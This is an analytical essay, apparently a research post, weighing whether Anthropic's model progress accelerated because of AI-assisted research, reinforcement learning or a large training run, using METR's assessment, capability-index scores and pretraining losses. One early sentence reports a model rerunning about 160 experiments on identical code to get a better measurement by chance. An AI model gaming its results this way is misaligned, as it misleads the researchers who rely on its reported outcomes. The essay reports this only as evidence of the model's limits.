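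Anthropic based its decision mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, rather than on these four points. The model didn't seem close to replacing the staff. In one case it ran about 160 extra experiments, often on identical code, to get a better measurement by chance. Outside testers saw more promise. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, though the testers thought the task was unusually easy to check. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

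### Todd's ranking

Todd considered four explanations for the model's lead on agentic coding (programming tasks that a model carries out over many steps). The two he found most plausible were that the lead was a fluke or a company catching up, and that it came from an unusually large training run. He didn't rule out the other two, general skills and AI-assisted research. He thought AI-assisted research could explain the lead only if it made progress about three times as fast. He accepted Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain in labour, which he converted to progress only 1.2 times as fast.

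The evidence from April and May supports his ranking of the large run ahead of the fluke. A pure fluke fits poorly with Epoch AI's cyber index, even allowing for the overlap between cybersecurity and coding. The catching-up explanation is compatible with the large run, because buying more compute is an obvious way for a company to catch up. A clearly longer time horizon would have been the best evidence for faster progress from general skills, but METR's tasks were too short to measure one.

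### Forecasts for the next models

Suppose Anthropic's next record-setting model arrived in October 2026, six months after Mythos Preview. The old AECI line would have risen 6.8 points by then. The explanations imply different forecasts of how far the new model would beat Mythos Preview and what would happen to Opus-sized models.

| Explanation | Gain over Mythos Preview by October | Opus-sized models |
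|---|---|---|
| Lucky or faulty score | About 1 point, and less of a lead on retesting | Stay near the old line |
| Large run, then back to the old path | About 1 point | Stay near the old line |
| Large run, with later runs equally far above the old path | About 7 points | Stay near the old line |
| Training compute now grows eightfold a year instead of fourfold | About 9 points | Stay near the old line unless their runs also grow faster |
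| Higher returns that double the slope | About 14 points | Rise if the method also works in smaller runs |
| AI-assisted research that doubles the slope | About 14 points, then more | Start to pull above the old line after a delay |

The eightfold forecast assumes that efficiency keeps growing threefold a year. It differs from the parallel-line forecast by only two points, which is too little to tell them apart using one model's results. A gain of 1 point would be easy to distinguish from a gain of 14, even with wide error bars. Gains from general skills would also be concentrated in long agentic tasks, whereas gains from better pretraining would be broader.

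The secret research advance makes the last column harder to interpret. If the advance worked at every model size, Opus-sized models would rise above the old trend line once Anthropic used it in them, even if AI hadn't sped up research. But they would jump only once and then improve at the old rate, whereas feedback from AI speeding up research should move them further above the line with each release.

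By the end of May, there was evidence on only part of the table. Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was about a point above the old line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview owed its lead to its size. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May, but Anthropic (2026) reported that it didn't advance beyond Mythos Preview, so the forecasts for the next record-setting model remained untested.

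## Test the explanation on later models

By October, Anthropic's next record-setting model would beat Mythos Preview by only about one point if one large run explained the lead, but by about 14 points if the slope had doubled. The forecasts differ because a steeper slope would keep adding points with every release, whereas a single large run would add them only once.

### Comparing like with like

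The scores have to come from one version of one index. Anthropic's old pace is 15.7 points a year in the earlier of its two April documents and 13.6 in the later one. Someone who took the old slope from the later document and the new slope from the earlier one could find a 15% acceleration even if the pace had never changed.

Model size also affects the comparison. If the old trend line runs through Opus models and the new one runs through the larger Mythos models, the move to a bigger tier looks like faster progress. But leaving out the larger models would miss some real progress, since building bigger models is one way a company improves its AI. It helps to draw two lines, one through the best model of any size and one through a single tier.

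Unreleased models belong in the test because a company can hold back its best model for months. The public record then shows a flat stretch followed by a sudden step, even if progress inside the company was smooth. Including these models means choosing between the date of internal use and the date of release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview widely six weeks before its announcement, and plotting it at the earlier date would add about 1.6 points to its lead over the old line. If an analyst dates recent models from internal use and older ones from release, the new slope will be too steep.

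### Opus 4.7 was a weak test

Opus 4.7 scored about a point above Anthropic's old trend line. That fits the idea that Mythos Preview led because of its size, but it is weak evidence about whether the slope changed. If Anthropic's pace had doubled when Opus 4.6 came out in February, scores would have been only about 2.6 points higher by mid-April. Training Opus 4.7 with 20% less compute than usual would have offset 1.1 of those points, at a return of five points per e-fold of compute. The old line also includes Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so if the pace picked up in autumn 2025, the line already contains part of the change.

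The score is still hard to explain if Mythos Preview's lead came from better algorithms, since Anthropic could presumably have used them in Opus 4.7 too. dprkay suggests that Anthropic would have had to cut Opus 4.7's training compute enough to cancel their effect. The two models' leads differ by 4.8 points, so the shortfall would have to be about 2.6-fold. That is possible for a model Anthropic wanted to be cheap to run, but it is a large assumption.

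Later Opus models fit the large-run explanation less well, because they climbed quickly instead of staying near the old line. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with only Opus models, the recent slope was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. Anthropic may have trained the newer Opus models partly on the outputs of Mythos models, which would pass the benefit of one large run to smaller models. The Opus models started 4.8 points behind and gained about seven points a year, so they would catch up around the end of 2026, and this source of faster growth would then have to end. dprkay considers training on Mythos outputs only a partial explanation, since Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line.

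Claude Mythos 5 belongs to the same tier as Mythos Preview, and its system card describes its AI-research capabilities as on the expected trend. That is less reassuring if the trend line was redrawn to include Mythos Preview, because the line would then already contain the jump or the bend. In a reply to Lifland (2026), *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a reader concludes from a chart Anthropic published in December that the two models share one pretraining run. If so, any gains in Mythos 5 over Mythos Preview came from later training and can't show whether Anthropic's pretraining runs kept growing.

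### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders got much better evidence on 5 November, when METR published its assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

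METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these figures from the assessment:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for that figure | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
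| With models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, though 1.3× or 3× wouldn't surprise it |

The choice of method affects the low end more than the scatter in the scores does. An analyst who made different but defensible choices could report a pace only 10% above the old one. The assessment also supports a narrower claim than some of the headlines made. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but the AECI covers tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

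METR suggests that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Catching up with rivals could also contribute.

METR says it is confident that the cause was not "an acceleration in the scaling of training compute", as quoted by dprkay. This is the most useful sentence in the assessment for testing an input explanation, because METR had seen the company's compute data. It counts against the idea that Anthropic's training runs had begun to grow faster every year. It is less clear whether it rules out a single large run. dprkay first took it as METR's reason for not fitting a jump, then wondered whether it applied only to the change in slope. Because the sentence is about training, Tadepalli could still be right that extra computing power for research experiments explains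 much of the acceleration.

A month later Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many took far fewer.

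Greenblatt's guesses for Mythos Preview were 5×10²⁶ and 10²⁷. "Most" allows exceptions, and a model that only selected organisations could use may not count as released. But if Mythos Preview was below 10²⁶, even the lower guess was more than five times too high. At a return of five, that error amounts to eight points, which is more than the model's lead over the old line. The comparison with Anthropic's earlier models is safer, since a run can be under 10²⁶ and still be five times the size of its predecessor. It no longer looks reasonable to estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips the company probably has.

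METR is more tentative about causes. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. The staff METR quotes also disagreed about the causes. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. Another favoured a non-AI factor that is redacted in the published text.

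### What the redactions leave

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR was allowed to say when Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

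The AECI chart is therefore the part of the case that METR could show. Mowshowitz infers that the redacted part is stronger, which seems likely. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. The redacted evidence may therefore not include a decisive chart.

METR's conclusion deserves some weight as testimony, even for readers who can't see the evidence. Its staff saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, along with forecasts for a future model. According to Mowshowitz, they hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and an evaluator that changes its mind after seeing the data is more persuasive than one that finds what it expected. The 80% figure is harder to use because, without the reasons for it, outsiders can't tell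 whether METR had good evidence on the share itself or had mainly ruled out some of the alternatives.

### Unreleased models and the single step

Anthropic's public models alone were consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and the same pace of progress before and after it. The unreleased models are too high on METR's chart to fit that pattern. Mowshowitz reports that they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

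The new data points are not all independent. Two of them share dates with public models, so dprkay infers that they are other versions of the same pretrained models. They differ from the public versions by 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Most of the new information comes from the other data points, especially METR's Model 4, which dprkay guesses is a Mythos model.

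The explanation can still include a jump, as in dprkay's fit of a step followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview's help with research to show up raised the ratio to 1.69. If the old slope was 13.6 points a year, 1.63 times that gives about 11 points in the six months after Mythos Preview, while METR's single bend gives about 14. Both are clearly above the one point expected after a temporary jump and the seven expected if only the level had changed. The remaining forecast, nine points, was based on training compute having begun to grow eightfold a year, which METR's compute finding makes unlikely.

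The explanation can now be tested on two more models. On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining losses and AECI scores. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, gives AECI scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those models came out in June 2024 and February 2025, eight months apart, so the early pace was about 15 points a year. These figures are enough to work out what each explanation predicts for mid-November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2.

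| Assumption | AECI in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Old line continues | 165 |
| Old line plus a permanent 5.8-point step | 171 |
| Slope 1.9 times as steep since October 2025 | 180 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, actual score | 179.4 |

The last forecast matches the result more closely than the data justify. A two-point error in either Sonnet score would move the old line by five to seven points in November 2026, and one of the unreleased models in METR's chart may have been an early Fable 5.2. Still, Fable 5.2 scores more than eight points above a forecast based on a step the size of Mythos Preview's lead, and that gap is over half a year of progress at the old pace.

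The other model is unreleased and dates from November. Lifland reports its score as 186.3, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2, and compares the gain with the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. A reader replied that a model keeping up that pace would have reached 185 by mid-November, so the new one was on trend. It is well above the steeper line in the table, but it would be level with that line if Anthropic released it about three months later. An analyst could therefore see a second jump or none, depending on whether the chart uses the November date or the release date.

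### One doubling at each company

A straight line at the new, steeper slope shows that something lasting changed, but not that AI caused it. nostalgebraist has made the best case for another cause, which starts from the observation that OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. OpenAI overtook its rivals after it sped up, so for a while its trend nearly matched the frontier's.

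Anthropic's break is visible in the public ECI, without the AECI or any unreleased models. It looks much like OpenAI's, with a sudden change and a roughly straight line on either side. Anthropic has improved slightly faster than OpenAI both before and after their respective breaks, which let it catch up and take the lead.

Nobody credited the 2024 break to coding agents, which were not good enough then. The late-2025 break has the same size and shape, yet people attribute it to AI doing research. If AI tools had doubled the pace again on top of reasoning training, nostalgebraist would expect the frontier to be moving about four times as fast as it did originally. It isn't, so Anthropic's break could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning alone, which arrived there a year later than at OpenAI.

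Some scores in Kaplan's post support this because they come from models with nearly the same pretraining loss, so the gains must have come from later training.

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
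| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so the losses can't be compared between companies, but the gains at constant loss can. OpenAI gained 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year. Anthropic gained 10 in eight months, or 15 a year, which was no faster than its usual pace. So Anthropic got less from later training in this period, as the late-arrival account requires. But it was already gaining something from it, with a reasoning model on sale eight months before METR's break. "Late" therefore has to mean that Anthropic was slow to scale up a method it was already using.

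METR accepts part of the objection in its assessment, saying that non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, reads it as saying that the pace may have picked up for a mixture of reasons, but that AI is now most of the reason it is still fast.

This account is coherent, but it requires a coincidence. If reinforcement learning supplied the extra speed in late 2025 and AI-assisted research supplies it now, the first effect must have faded about as quickly as the second grew, or the slope would have changed again. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the first would fade, and dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of training compute may now be too high to double again. The scores are also noisy enough to hide a second, smaller change. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5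 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. A handover from one cause to the other would look roughly like that, though the data can be explained without one.

The unreleased November model also counts against a pure late-arrival explanation. 机器之心 reports a large drop in its pretraining loss as well as a higher capability score. The drop suggests that some progress came from something besides reinforcement learning. But this is only one model, and it can't explain what happened a year earlier.

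Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain found that the losses fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) replied that public information could explain most of the break. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, fixing pretraining let OpenAI apply those ideas together and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat and says METR should have included it.

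Anthropic may have been late to reasoning training and OpenAI late to pretraining. Each company's progress would then accelerate sharply on a different measure, without AI having sped up research at either. But I expect the gains from catching up to run out, while gains from AI speeding up research should continue.

OpenAI's loss has started falling faster, but its capability scores haven't shown a matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a 5 December note in which METR researchers proposed a possible reason. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a model can get much better at predicting text without gaining as much from working through a problem at length. That could be why the loss breaks its trend while the ECI and METR's own capability index don't. METR presents this as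 a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If it is right, the lack of a second bend in OpenAI's scores is weaker evidence against AI-assisted research than nostalgebraist assumes.

### Data that would decide it

The most useful missing data is how much compute Anthropic used for reinforcement learning on each model. If that amount rose steeply in late 2025 and has since levelled off, late arrival would explain the start of the acceleration but not its continuation. If it is still rising as steeply as before, AI's share is probably well below 80%. METR has seen figures of this kind, but they aren't public.

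Anthropic could also measure algorithmic efficiency directly by training small models with its recipes from October 2024, 2025 and 2026 and publishing how much compute each needs to reach the same result. A larger efficiency gain in the second year than in the first would show that research had sped up, but the company would still have to separate the effect of AI from that of more staff and more experiments.

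Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Only the compute allocation is directly relevant to this dispute, and only if it separates reinforcement learning, pretraining and experiments. The share of work that AI performs is a poor measure of speed, because AI can write nearly all of a company's code while the researchers still wait for the same experiments to finish.

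Even without new disclosures, scores in 2027 should help narrow down the explanations. If Anthropic's extra speed came from scaling up reinforcement learning, and that scaling has reached its limit, its slope should fall from about 28 points a year towards 15. After six months, forecasts based on those two slopes would differ by more than six points, and two or three record-setting models would probably be enough to tell which was right. A second doubling of the ECI slope at OpenAI, without a new kind of training, would be good evidence for AI-assisted research as the cause.

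### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due in substantial part to automated research. In August, the company said publicly that it had not reached this threshold. According to Benzinga's (2026) summary of that month's risk report, AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic lowered its confidence in this judgement because its task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

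The private version of the report was closer to the threshold of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Given the error bars, that seems right. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

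By early November, Anthropic had changed its wording. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks it already has, because METR found both a doubling and a plausible role for automation.

Whether Anthropic has met the "twice as fast" threshold depends on the baseline. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then supplies 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so without AI the pace would be 1.18 times the old one. AI has therefore multiplied today's pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. If the policy's baseline is the pace Anthropic would have now without AI, the company is below the threshold, and at an 80% share the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to cross it. If the baseline is the historical pace,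 1.9 is so close to two that noise in the estimate could put the company on either side of the threshold.

The policy's text supports either reading. It refers to the pace expected without significant AI contributions, which suggests the stricter test. But it also requires only that automation be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, which would be odd if AI had to supply all of it. Cotra's conclusion follows fairly naturally from the historical baseline, but not from the baseline without significant AI contributions.

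She also cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models speed them up about twelvefold, close to the tenfold she thinks a doubling requires. The match is less impressive because in April they reported a fourfold speed-up, when Greenblatt thought the true gain was about 1.55-fold. If they exaggerate to the same degree now, on a logarithmic scale, the true gain is about 2.2-fold, which Greenblatt's formula converts to overall progress only 1.4 times as fast. However, he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, so METR's finding may mean that he discounted the employees' reports too heavily.
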